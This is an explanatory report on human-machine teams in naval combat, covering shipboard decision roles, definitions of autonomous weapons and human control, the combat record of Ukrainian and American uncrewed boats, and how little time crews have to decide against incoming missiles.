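# Human-machine teams in naval combat and the procedures they need before lethal engagements

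## What is a human-machine team at sea, and what does it do in a fight?

A human-machine team is a group of people and automated or autonomous systems that share the tasks of a mission, with people responsible for the result. Navies have worked this way since warships first carried computers that could track aircraft and help aim missiles. More recently, some of the people have worked away from the ship. In July 2026 the United States sent uncrewed boats into combat for the first time, against an Iranian naval base, and that autumn an uncrewed 42-metre vessel sailed with an American aircraft carrier.

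Researchers usually describe a simple division of labour between people and machines. In *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024) make people responsible for the overall mission and its high-level decisions, while machines process data and carry out assigned tasks. These roles are hard to separate in a naval fight because nearly everything people know when they make the high-level decision has reached them through the machines.

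### The combat information center

The crew of a warship fights from the combat information center, a compartment full of displays where sailors build a picture of the contacts around the ship and direct its weapons. The posts there vary with the ship and its state of readiness. The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an older information sheet for junior officers, describes the American arrangement.

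The commanding officer, or captain, answers for the ship. The tactical action officer acts for the captain in using weapons and defending the ship, and takes charge of the compartment in wartime or when the crew goes to battle stations. The captain must designate each qualified officer in writing, and usually also grants weapons release authority, the power to order weapons fired.

Other sailors supply the tactical action officer with information. Detector-trackers follow surface and air contacts, and an identification operator works out what each one is. An electronic warfare supervisor must tell the officer at once about any threatening radar signal. The officer sends orders to the ship's weapons coordinator, who passes them to the gun and missile teams by voice or through the combat system.

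### One engagement, step by step

*Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, a passage in a US Navy training manual from about 2000, describes an imaginary engagement from the tactical action officer's point of view. A guided missile cruiser is sailing with a battle group that is on alert about 300 nautical miles off the coast of "Nation Q", which has threatened its neighbours and broken off relations with the United States.

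**Detection.** An alarm sounds on the ship's electronic support equipment, passive receivers that pick up other people's radars. The equipment measures the signal, compares it with a stored library of known radars and displays a line showing the direction it came from. An officer tells the captain while data links send the information to the other ships. The line doesn't show distance, so the contact's position is unknown until the long-range search radar picks up a faint return along the same bearing.

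During tracking, a second radar measures the contact's height as it closes, and the plot shows its course and speed accurately. The officer concludes from the radar's fine range resolution that the contact is probably a single aircraft, and keeps watching it.

**Identification.** The electronic support equipment has meanwhile classified the signal as coming from a Nation Q attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. The identification therefore rests on matching a received signal to a library entry. Nobody in the story calls the pilot by radio or sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, the coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, although a real combat information center can do both.

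**The decision to fire.** When the aircraft is close to the range at which it could launch a missile, an operator reports that its radar has switched from searching to following one target, a sign that a launch is imminent. Machines supply this cue, and the officer judges without their help that it shows hostile intent under the rules of engagement, the orders that say when and against whom the ship may use force. The officer tells the team, selects a surface-to-air missile and alerts the commander who coordinates the group's air defence.

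**Firing.** The fire control computer predicts where the missile can meet the aircraft. The officer hears that the weapon system has locked on, then authorises "batteries release". The missile flies at more than twice the speed of sound while the ship tracks it and the aircraft and sends corrections. A proximity fuze sets off the warhead, with no person involved after the launch.

**Damage assessment.** The radar tracks the aircraft as it falls into the sea, and the electronic support equipment goes silent. In the story, the engagement ends there, but in a real fight someone has to judge from the same displays whether to fire again.

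The officer in charge decides whether the contact is hostile, which weapon to use and when to release it. Machines do most of the measuring before these decisions and most of the work after them. The time available for each decision depends on the incoming weapon and how far away the ship first detects it.

### Three kinds of team

The cruiser is the oldest kind of team, a crewed ship with automated defences. The people and machines are on the same ship, so an operator who doubts a display can ask the sailor at the next console, and the crew will suffer the consequences if the defences fail.

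The operators of a remotely operated boat are not aboard and see what its sensors and radio link provide. The American example is the Corsair, built by Saronic. Military Times' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026) describes a 24-foot craft that can reach 35 knots and carry 1,000 pounds over more than 1,000 nautical miles. In the Middle East, the boats belong to Task Force 59, the US Navy unit for uncrewed systems and artificial intelligence. Since January 2024, the task force has had a subordinate group that deploys such systems with specialised operators.

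The third kind is a larger vessel that mostly directs itself while working with crewed ships. Seahawk, which sailed with the carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt in 2026, displaces 145 tons. Its maker, Leidos, says it avoids collisions and steers around restricted areas by itself, and can switch to another communications path if the main one fails (ExecutiveBiz, *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*, 2026). In testing, Seahawk reached the waypoints its operators had set without satellite navigation. Its sister vessel, Sea Hunter, travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Pearl Harbor to San Diego.

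Those tasks are all seamanship rather than fighting. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* notes that Seahawk was unarmed when the Navy took delivery in 2021 and was meant to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Navy has not released Seahawk's present configuration. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, spoke of "having more guns out there", but he may have been talking about the future.

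The last two kinds of team overlap. The Corsair can run autonomously or under remote supervision (gCaptain, *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz*, 2026), so the same boat can switch between them during a single trip.

### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Hagos and colleagues use "automation" for systems that follow prewritten rules and cope badly with situations the rules do not cover. The cruiser's receivers are automated in this sense when they look up a radar signal in a library. An autonomous system can perceive, plan and act towards a goal without constant human intervention, as Sea Hunter did on its passage to San Diego. Autonomy comes in degrees, and many naval systems fall between the two.

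The usual test for weapons is narrower and depends on who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, attacks only targets that a person has selected. The missile in the training story is semi-autonomous because the officer chose the aircraft and the equipment did the rest. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as any system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator," as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

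That definition expressly includes supervised autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets themselves while a person watches and can stop them. Phalanx, the radar-directed gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles, works this way in its automatic mode, so the American definition of autonomous weapons covers a gun that has been at sea since about 1980. The term is still contested, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a serious gap now that the Pentagon is putting more artificial intelligence into weapons.

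A person "in the loop" must approve each attack, as the tactical action officer does with "batteries release". A person "on the loop" can only veto attacks, like a sailor who watches Phalanx in automatic mode and can make it hold fire. If the person does nothing, a weapon with someone in the loop won't fire, but one with someone on the loop will. American policy does not require a person in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although many officials speak as if it did.

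A vessel's autonomy is distinct from that of its weapons, though the two are easily confused. Sea Hunter can cross an ocean by itself, but the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not apply to it because it is unarmed. A destroyer with 300 people aboard, by contrast, may carry a gun that selects its own targets. An explosive boat is both a vessel and a munition. If a person chooses the building it will hit and the boat only navigates there, it is a semi-autonomous weapon, even if no one steers it.

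The US Navy has recently begun using "autonomy" to also mean independence from headquarters. According to Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026), Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the service, plans to use "Delegated Autonomy Levels" to set what a unit may do without waiting for higher command. The levels will apply to crewed ships as well as uncrewed ones.

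### Why a skirmish is harder than open battle

The training story is an easy case because relations have already broken down, the officer has one contact to worry about, and the contact's radar matches a known enemy type. A skirmish offers few of these advantages. It is a short, local exchange of fire in which intentions are unclear and often no one has declared war.

Much of the traffic is likely to be civilian. Tankers, fishing boats and airliners keep using the same narrow waters and the airspace above them while the navies face each other. The trackers and the identification operator therefore have many contacts to sort, most of them harmless, and a mistake about any of them can kill people who have no part in the conflict.

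Intent is even harder to determine, because sensors measure position, speed and emissions, and someone has to infer the purpose. In 2023 the US Navy sent an uncrewed boat through the Strait of Hormuz with two crewed Coast Guard cutters. An Iranian drone and at least one Revolutionary Guard fast-attack vessel came to watch, according to Marine Technology News' *US Navy Sends a USV Through the Strait of Hormuz*, and the transit passed without incident. But a drone that is only watching can produce the same radar track as one that is passing the boat's position to a missile battery.

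The rules of engagement make that inference decisive. In open battle a commander can declare an enemy force hostile, and crews may then attack whatever they identify as part of it. Short of that, the rules generally allow a crew to fire only in response to a hostile act or a clear sign that one is imminent, so the crew has to judge what a contact is about to do. Machines are good at identifying contacts, since that comes down to matching signals and tracks against known types. They help much less with judging what a contact will do next, so people do more of the work in a skirmish. Waiting for a clearer sign is risky because the other side may shoot first. The officer in the training story fires because of one change in the aircraft's radar, before it has launched any missile. In a tense strait, a pilot might make the same change to intimidate the ship.

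Political conditions can also change before a deployment ends. A ceasefire between the United States and Iran began on April 8, 2026. Military Times reported that by mid-July President Trump had declared it over, although Iran had agreed to keep negotiating, and that American forces were striking Iranian targets beside one of the world's main shipping routes.

### The dispute over the word "team"

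Much of the military literature uses the word "team" quite literally. *A Flank Bell* (USNI Blog, 2021) calls for people and machines to serve "as teammates versus individual contributors", and SCSP (2024) expects "interdependent" human-machine teams to be a key part of how Western countries deter or win a great-power war.

Shelley Gallup and Mark Nissen of the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey think "team" is the wrong word for the relation between humans and machines. In *Human Machine Interactions as Partnership*, they compare using it to saying that a driver "teams" with a car by switching on cruise control. Teammates are aware of each other and of their shared goal. Gallup and Nissen argue that nobody has defined what such awareness would be in a machine, and that what people call a team consists of algorithms, designed in advance, that help a human decide.

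Gallup and Nissen instead propose a "partnership" in which the machine resolves data and the human recognises context and has the last word. Their reasoning draws on Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control systems. He held that a controller can keep a system within bounds only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances it meets. War produces more kinds of disturbance than any set of training examples contains, so they conclude that present machines should not hold weapons release authority. They would have the machine act within a "window of tolerance" and work out a response with the human when something falls outside it. Commander's intent, the weapons available and the willingness to take casualties would widen or narrow the window. In a skirmish, where the rules are tighter, the window ought to be narrow and the machine ought to consult the human often.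 But they doubt that a person on another ship can reliably control an uncrewed ship's weapons, since that requires clear and constant communications.

The objection to "team" is sound about awareness, but it also applies to "partnership", since partners are people too. Gallup and Nissen also recommend some anthropomorphism so that the human feels understood, and they have used the older word, in *Manned-Unmanned Teaming in Distributed Maritime Operations* (Nissen and Gallup 2019). That study simulated 24 versions of a surveillance mission, combining six degrees of machine autonomy with four levels of interdependence between crewed and uncrewed units. Both factors had large effects on performance, as did the command arrangements. The simulation included no decision to fire, but it suggests that how a navy divides and connects the work matters more than what it calls the arrangement.

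The word "team" still has consequences aboard ship. Sailors who think of the combat system as a teammate may expect it to warn them when something looks wrong, as a colleague would, but it will do so only if a designer foresaw that kind of problem. The word can also blur responsibility, because a machine cannot share blame as human teammates do. Planners who take the word seriously, though, will remember that the team's human members need preparation. CNA, a research centre that advises the Navy, reviewed Department of the Navy strategy documents in *Addressing AI's Operational Challenges* and found too little attention to what the new systems require beyond equipment, above all in personnel, training and education. James Wirtz, also at the Naval Postgraduate School, argues for totally autonomous naval platforms in *Get the People Off the Boat* (2025). Even then, someone ashore or on another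 ship would have to decide where to send such a vessel and what it may attack.

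## What have uncrewed vessels done in combat so far?

Most of the combat record of uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), boats with nobody aboard, comes from Ukraine. It entered the 2022 war with almost no warships, and its explosive boats have since helped to drive Russia's Black Sea Fleet from its main base in Crimea. The United States has used USVs in one strike and one rescue, both in the summer of 2026. How much the machines did themselves depends on who steered each boat, who chose its target and who could still have stopped the attack. Ukrainian officers have talked fairly freely about who steered the boats and chose the targets, but much less about who could have stopped an attack. They also have an interest in publicising their hits.

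### How Ukraine operates its boats

Ukraine's domestic security service, the SBU, runs a boat called the Sea Baby, and the country's military intelligence service runs the Magura (Military Times (2026)). The navy has a third type, the Sargan-3000. The Magura V5, the best known of them, is 5.5 metres long and carries up to 250 kilograms of explosive. The commander of Group 13, the unit that operates it, uses the call sign "Thirteen".

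A Magura travels on autopilot for most of a mission, Thirteen explained in NV's *How Ukrainian naval drones force Russian fleet to abandon Crimea* (2024). Group 13's operators steer it themselves for the attack, after learning that a target has left port. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals footage of uncrewed surface vessels* (Hubina, 2025) describes a control station shown in a documentary film. The operator sits at an aircraft-style yoke and a throttle and wears goggles that show a panorama stitched from several cameras. Nearby screens show views from a thermal camera and aft-facing cameras.

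The hull rises only about half a metre above the water, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review, so the camera cannot see far. From a camera one metre up, the horizon is less than four kilometres away, and the operators depend on other people to find the target. NV reports that Group 13 receives data on enemy ships from various sources and has recruited shipbuilding specialists who look for weak points in ships' hulls and simulate attacks.

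The boats attack in groups, and people assign each boat a role. Thirteen calls the first boat a "bully" that has to start a fight, wherever it hits (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *The first drone is a “bully”* (2024)). If a floating barrier blocks a harbour, an operator can order the lead boat to detonate and clear a path for the others.

The SBU's operators work from a van full of screens. In *Ukraine reveals ‘sea baby’ drones that could change the war with Russia* (Lukatsky and Gatopoulos, 2025), one of them said that the crew's cohesion was probably the most important thing. Neither service's account identifies anyone with the formal authority to release weapons that an American tactical action officer has. An SBU general, Ivan Lukashevych, said that the newest Sea Babies have "AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting". This is the agency's description of its own product, and Lukashevych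 gave no combat example.

### Attacks on ships

Group 13 made its first successful attack in May 2023, when three Maguras approached the Russian intelligence ship Ivan Khurs near the Bosphorus at dawn, in fog. The ship's crew damaged two. The third hit the ship, which still returned to Sevastopol. Thirteen recalls that the boats were having communication problems at the time.

Group 13 was after a different target on the night in February 2024 when it sank the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025). New intelligence revealed a Russian ship heading straight for the group's boats, and the operators quickly redirected them. Since the operators could change the target with the boats already at sea, they could presumably also have called off the attack, at least until the last moments.

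In March 2024 the unit hunted the patrol ship Sergei Kotov for almost two days. The ship fled among civilian vessels and made 90-degree turns within seconds. Eight boats attacked; the Russians damaged three, and the other five hit and sank the ship. Among published cases, this comes closest to a hard identification problem, because the operators had to keep track of one moving warship in civilian traffic. Thirteen described the ship's agility but not how the operators avoided hitting a merchant vessel.

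The SBU has also used its boats to lay mines. In 2023, a team tracked warships and civilian traffic near Crimea for six weeks, then sent Sea Babies to plant two mines in the approaches to a bay (Militarnyi's *5 Russian Ships Hit Mines From Ukrainian-Made Naval Drones*). The missile ship Samum struck one on 14 September, just after a cruise missile attack on the bay. The team had chosen a location rather than a specific ship, and relied on its study of the traffic to predict which ships would pass. Unless a mine has a remote switch, nobody can deactivate it when the wrong ship approaches.

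Some of the crewed targets have been merchant ships. In November 2025 Sea Babies struck the Kairos and the Virat, Gambian-flagged tankers in the "shadow fleet" that carries Russian oil despite sanctions. All 25 people aboard the Kairos had to leave the ship. Antena 3's *Ucraina a lovit petrolierele din flota-fantomă a Rusiei* (2025) reports that a Ukrainian security source claimed critical damage to both tankers, while the Turkish authorities found only minor damage to the Virat. A tanker gives off no radar signal that marks it as hostile, so the attackers must have identified these two mainly from tracking data and cargo records, which people can check before an uncrewed boat leaves harbour.

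The SBU credits sea drones with successful attacks on 11 Russian vessels. *From steppe to sea, a Ukrainian drone unit hunts Russian ships* (Karazy and Peleschuk, 2026) gives a much larger figure of more than 180 vessels and other targets at sea within a few weeks of 2026. That figure is for units based far inland, which probably use flying drones, so the two totals may not be comparable.

### Boats that shoot at aircraft

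Russia began hunting the boats with helicopters and warplanes in 2024, and Ukraine responded by arming some of them with machine guns and then with air-to-air missiles. On 31 December 2024 a Magura fired R-73 missiles at Russian Mi-8 helicopters off Crimea. Ukrainian military intelligence first claimed one destroyed and one damaged (Rozouvan, in *Ukraine says Magura V5 USV downed Russian Mi-8 helicopter with adapted AAM*). By Thirteen's briefing a year later, the claim was two destroyed and a third damaged.

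The best-known claim is that Maguras shot down two Su-30 fighters near Novorossiysk on 2 May 2025. Kyrylo Budanov, then the head of Ukraine's military intelligence, told The War Zone that three boats took part and two of them fired (*Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats*, 2025). The loss of one aircraft is well supported, since Russian commentators conceded it and a civilian ship rescued the crew. Only Ukraine's account supports the second loss, which The War Zone could not verify and of which there is no video.

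The Sidewinder missile that Budanov named has a seeker with a fairly narrow field of view. The War Zone points out that unless the launcher swivels, the whole boat has to turn towards the aircraft before the missile can lock on. After launch the missile homes on heat by itself. It will follow an airliner's engines as readily as a fighter's, so whoever fires it has to identify the aircraft first. Ukraine has not said publicly whether a person or software did the aiming. Budanov told NV in 2024 that specialists were training an AI system to find, track and shoot down aerial targets, and called the task difficult but achievable.

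Ukraine has also launched small interceptor drones from boats. Their maker, Wild Hornets, has described one success, in which an operator piloted the interceptor against a Russian Shahed attack drone (Janes).

### What jamming does to the team

An operator who steers by camera needs a link that carries video. In September 2022, Ukraine sent prototype boats against the frigate Admiral Makarov at Sevastopol, but they lost their connection through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, about 70 kilometres from the target (Kyiv Post).

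Later boats have more ways to navigate and communicate, including inertial guidance, which needs no outside signal, and radios that relay messages from boat to boat. Group 13 studies the jamming around each target and equips the boats to match. Even so, in June 2026 the Ukrainian navy completely lost control of a boat because of Russian jamming, and the boat drifted towards Romania, according to the navy's statement in Interfax-Ukraine's *Uncrewed surface vessel loses control under influence of Russian EW* (2026).

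On 5 June a sea drone blew itself up in the civilian part of the Romanian port of Constanța. The authorities had cleared the area and nobody was hurt. They had not officially established whose drone it was when Romania Insider published *Constanța Port drone explosion*, although Ukraine's statement came within hours. Censor.NET reported in *Incident involving maritime drone in Romania* that the drone had got stuck in a pollution barrier a few hundred metres from a large oil terminal. If this was the jammed boat, the barrier and the evacuation prevented casualties when its operators could no longer do so.

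Designers can counter jamming by automating more of the boat's functions. A remote pilot normally controls the Sea Baby, but Military Times reports that its AI-assisted navigation and targeting let it operate autonomously when the enemy jams its communications. Such a boat therefore makes the most decisions for itself when no operator can recall it. There is no public information on how often a Sea Baby has finished an attack in this mode or whether it can change targets in it.

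Russia also depends on Starlink, but its access is less reliable. After Ukrainian forces destroyed a group of Russian boats on 23 June 2026, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said the boats carried Starlink terminals because Russia had no other long-range means of control (Konyk (2026), in *Russian attempt to attack Ukraine's coast with uncrewed surface vessels*). SpaceX has tried since February to block unregistered terminals in the region, and some Russian units have tried to pay Ukrainian civilians to register them (The Maritime Executive). The adviser's claim may be too strong, because Russian boats also work with Geran attack drones, which watch from above and relay the boats' radio signals, according to Sutton (2026), in *World’s First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success*.

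### The first fight between uncrewed boats

On 12 September 2026 the Ukrainian navy announced that a Sargan-3000 had sunk a Russian attack boat in the Black Sea, and called the engagement the first battle between uncrewed boats. Military intelligence had found the Russian boat, which Sutton identified from the footage as a small explosive type. The Sargan carried a 12.7 mm machine gun on a Norwegian-made remote mount.

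Human operators did the fighting on the Ukrainian side. In the navy's video, the operator fires short bursts at close range, in fairly calm water, into the Russian boat's hull, mast and antennas until the boat sinks by the stern (The Maritime Executive, *Ukraine Wins "World's First" Unmanned-Vessel Naval Battle*, 2026). The Russian boat apparently had no weapon to fire back with. The Kyiv Independent reported the navy's account in *'First-ever battle'* but could not verify it, and *The first USV duel* (2026), an analysis in Warsight, leaves open whether the clash was unscripted.

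"Duel" overstates this engagement. The Sargan's opponent could not shoot and had nobody aboard who might be killed by mistake, and another service had already found it. A Sea Baby arguably faced a harder test in 2023, when three crewed Russian patrol boats caught it on a minelaying trip and it hit one of them with a grenade launcher.

### Benghazi

Ukraine's most distant attack on a warship took place on 22 November 2026 in the Libyan port of Benghazi. A "mother ship" released seven boats near the port, where the Russian corvette Merkury had stopped for fuel and supplies. Libyan officials said that the defenders intercepted at least four boats and that two hit the ship, wounding at least 10 people (KIOS's *Zelenskyy hails Ukraine's attack on a Russian warship* (2026)). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy claimed that the ship sank, while the Libyans said it was severely damaged. Satellite imagery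 supports Zelenskyy's claim, showing the ship capsized and mostly sunk, with only the bow above water (Arab News' *Libya’s eastern government suspects drone attack caused explosion on Russian ship*).

The SBU said that it carried out the attack, so people had clearly chosen the ship. Libyan sources told Sky News Arabia that the recovered wreckage included Starlink equipment (*بنغازي تشهد هجوما بحريا جديدا واعتراض أكثر من 12 مسيرة*). Operators could have used it to steer from far away, but its presence doesn't prove that they steered until the end of the attack.

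Hours later a sea drone hit a Maltese-flagged merchant ship off the same coast, and outside observers struggled to identify it. The SBU said it had struck the Angara, a sanctioned cargo ship that carried Russian military equipment. Independent analysts had suggested another vessel, the Ascalon, and UNN's *New details have emerged about attacks on Russian warships* (2026) treated the question as open. The attackers may have known exactly which ship they were targeting. But a merchant ship's flag, name and cargo can give conflicting evidence about what it is, and an operator can resolve very little of that through a camera on a low boat.

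### The American record

The US Navy set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain in 2021, and the unit's early work was mostly surveillance. In a 2022 exercise its vessels identified training targets and passed the information to command centres ashore. It began fielding the Corsair in the Middle East in late March 2026.

The Corsair's first publicised mission was a rescue. In June an Army Apache helicopter crashed off Oman during a patrol, and a Corsair picked up the two crew members and carried them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. A spokesman for US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed this to Reuters, according to gCaptain. The spokesman did not say whether an operator guided the boat to the survivors.

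Separately, in December 2025 CENTCOM created Task Force Scorpion Strike, the American military's first squadron of one-way attack drones in the Middle East, and in August 2026 it announced Falcon Strike, a multinational task force whose drones will attack from the air, the surface and under water (Military Times).

The United States first used sea drones in combat between those two announcements. On 12 July 2026, three Corsairs hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base, as part of a wave of strikes that also involved fighter aircraft, warships and aerial drones. CENTCOM released a 25-second video in which the boats approach separately and explode on impact. It combines footage from a drone overhead and from one boat as it nears the pier (D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time*).

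CENTCOM has confirmed the use of the boats, the date and the target. The figures for the Corsair's range, speed and payload come from Saronic. So does the description of the boat as needing only "limited human intervention", which Anadolu took from the company's website. Press reports often call the boat autonomous, but CENTCOM used the word "unmanned", which means only that nobody was aboard.

American commanders chose the target, since planners select fixed sites such as a maintenance facility in advance. Who steered the boats is not public. The onboard camera could have served a remote pilot or just recorded a run that software controlled. Someone was evidently able to watch from above, but CENTCOM has not revealed whether that person could have turned the boats away, or how late.

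Less is known about underwater operations. The Navy's *Fighting Instructions* of February 2026 assign uncrewed underwater vehicles to survey and mine warfare, and a US official told Military Times that American forces were using uncrewed systems on, above and below the sea. The official gave no details of mine clearance in the Strait of Hormuz. Identification is less of a problem in mine clearance, because a mine on the seabed doesn't manoeuvre and has no crew, and an operator can usually take a second look at a sonar image before destroying anything.

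### Moving, crewed and ambiguous targets

Because a pier doesn't move, planners can identify it from satellite images days ahead, and a boat only has to reach the right coordinates and get past the defences. Bandar Abbas therefore tested navigation and the boats' ability to survive the approach, but hardly tested target identification. The same is true of the Merkury, which had a crew but was tied up in port.

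Ukraine's attacks on ships under way are better evidence. They show that remote operators with good intelligence can follow a crewed warship that is trying to escape, and can switch targets during a mission. But this was open war, and Ukrainian forces could attack any Russian warship they recognised. The operators had to identify the ship but did not have to judge whether it was about to attack, which is the question that decides most skirmishes. Nothing in the published record suggests that a boat's software has ever had to determine this either.

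Ukrainian and American announcements are about hits, so they also leave out the cases that would reveal most about human control. If an operator broke off an attack because a contact looked doubtful, that would show the operator had the information and the time to stop it.

Joshua Tallis, an analyst at CNA, sees surveillance as the proven strength of uncrewed systems and told Military Times that there is not yet enough evidence of a meaningful change in the use of uncrewed boats for strikes. The American incident closest to a skirmish supports his caution. When two Iranian boats tried to seize a Saildrone, an uncrewed surface vessel, in the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM said "U.S. forces" destroyed them. The Saildrone's only known role was as the vessel the two sides were fighting over.

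## How much time does a crew have to decide?

A crew's decision time depends mainly on how far away the ship's sensors detect a threat and how fast it approaches. The crew may have several minutes to deal with a small boat, but almost no time to deal with a fast missile flying just above the waves.

### The radar horizon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low missile until it is close. Many anti-ship missiles exploit this by sea skimming, which means flying only a few metres above the water. The greatest distance at which a ship's radar can normally see such a missile is

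d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The constant includes an allowance for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly downwards. RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon Line of Sight* has the same rule in nautical miles and feet, with a constant of 1.23.

For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in 92 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second, it takes 28 seconds. A taller mast helps only a little. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* (2026) gives a distance of 31.8 km for a radar at 30 metres, which adds 14 seconds against the slower missile and four against the faster one.

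Ships often detect sea skimmers later than this. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) put the practical horizon at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) in *Integrated Ship Defense*, which describes the Ship Self-Defense System that links the sensors and weapons of American aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. Some weather traps radar waves near the surface, which lets radar reach much further but also brings in echoes from land. During one sea trial, echoes from several hundred miles away caused dense false alarms.

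### A time budget for one missile

The crew can't use all 92 seconds to decide, because the radar has to confirm that the echo is a real object, a person or a computer has to identify it, and an interceptor has to launch and reach it. The time budget below assumes that the ship fires one interceptor, which averages 700 metres per second and must meet the missile at least 5 km away. The times for the other steps are round, illustrative figures.

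| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 s | 28 s |
| Last 5 km, kept as a safety margin | −17 s | −5 s |
| Confirming the track | −5 s | −5 s |
| Identification | −5 s | −5 s |
| Launch | −3 s | −3 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −7 s | −7 s |
| **Left for a person** | **55 s** | **3 s** |

Prengaman and colleagues give 15 seconds as a typical time for a manual decision, which fits easily into the first column but is too long for the second. With their shorter horizon of 18.5 km, the slower missile leaves 25 seconds for a person. The faster one leaves no time, because the machine's own steps take about seven seconds longer than the time available. The equipment would have to work faster even if no person were involved. Ousborne, in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, described radar upgrades in 1993 that would cut the time to form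 a track from several seconds to under one.

The 55-second estimate is also optimistic because it assumes the first interceptor hits. If each shot has a probability p of stopping the missile, M shots stop it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. Three shots at 80% each give 99.2%, and Prengaman and colleagues conclude that a ship typically needs three chances to reach the level of safety the Navy wants. If the crew waits to see the result of each shot, taking two seconds to judge it and three to launch again, the first interceptor has to meet the missile at about 14 km instead of 5 km. That leaves the person 13 seconds to decide. A captain can avoid the wait by firing two or three interceptors together, but this empties the magazine sooner.

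### What commanders in the Red Sea reported

From late 2023 the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, fired missiles and drones at merchant ships and warships in the Red Sea. American officers who served there have given the clearest public figures for how long a crew has to decide in combat.

Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of American forces in the Middle East, told the CBS programme 60 Minutes in February 2024 that a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot down an anti-ship ballistic missile, which travels at about five times the speed of sound. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, gave the same range in the programme, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. Smith added that the ship could see such a missile one to two minutes before it arrived.

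Commander Jeremy Robertson of USS Carney, whose crew had engaged Houthi weapons 51 times, told reporters in May 2024 that responding to an anti-ship ballistic missile took nine to 20 seconds from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time the crew had to work out whether the missile was inbound and within reach of the ship's weapons, and make sure that nobody was on deck.

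These are spoken estimates rather than timings from the ships' recordings, and the officers may have been estimating different intervals. Robertson seems to include detection, while Cooper and Smith refer only to the captain's decision. Ballistic missiles also climb far above the horizon, so the formula for sea skimmers doesn't apply to them. But the proportions are similar, with the captain getting a small part of the one or two minutes and tracking and the interceptor's flight presumably taking up most of the rest.

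The captains also had a fairly narrow question to answer. Robertson's checks did not cover who had launched the missile or whether it might be civilian, because nothing civilian falls towards a ship at that speed. They often had some warning too. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group, told 60 Minutes that a Houthi surveillance drone would appear and an attack would follow five or 10 minutes later.

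### Phalanx and USS Gravely

Phalanx, a ship's last defence against missiles, is a 20 mm rotary cannon. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it is the only close-in weapon in service that can search, detect, evaluate, track, fire and check the result by itself. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and holds 1,550, enough for about 21 seconds of firing.

The destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun against a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea on 30 January 2024. Four American officials told CNN that the missile came within a mile of the ship (Liebermann and Bertrand, *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*). Destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. A senior defence official separately confirmed that Gravely used the gun (Military Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024), and the ship's captain later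 discussed the engagement on the Sea Control podcast (*Red Sea Combat with CDR Brian C. Sánchez*). US Central Command confirmed that Gravely shot the missile down but did not specify whether the ship was its target (The Maritime Executive, *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer*, 2024).

Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, estimated that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour and was about four seconds from the ship when the gun destroyed it. The burst probably lasted two or three seconds, he told Lendon in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. His estimate is consistent with the officials' account, since a missile at that speed covers a mile in six seconds. The officials did not say whether the gun was in automatic mode. If it was, a sailor watching it had only those few seconds to veto its fire, and a mistaken veto could have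 let the missile hit the ship.

They also did not explain why the missile got so close. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested to Military Times that it may have flown too low for the ship to detect it until it was well inside the range of the longer-range missiles. The ship may also have fired other weapons and missed. The case shows that a crew can lose most of its available time even against a fairly slow missile, but it is not evidence that a person decided too slowly.

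A gun that fires this late offers limited protection against faster weapons. Schuster estimated that about 2% of the debris from a slow cruise missile might reach the ship, but up to 70% from a supersonic or ballistic missile.

### Boats leave minutes, but groups use them up

A 35-knot boat first seen at 10 km takes about nine minutes to reach a stationary ship. In that time the crew can hail the boat by radio, study it through a camera, and change course to see whether it follows. An officer who is still unsure can wait another minute and still have time to fire.

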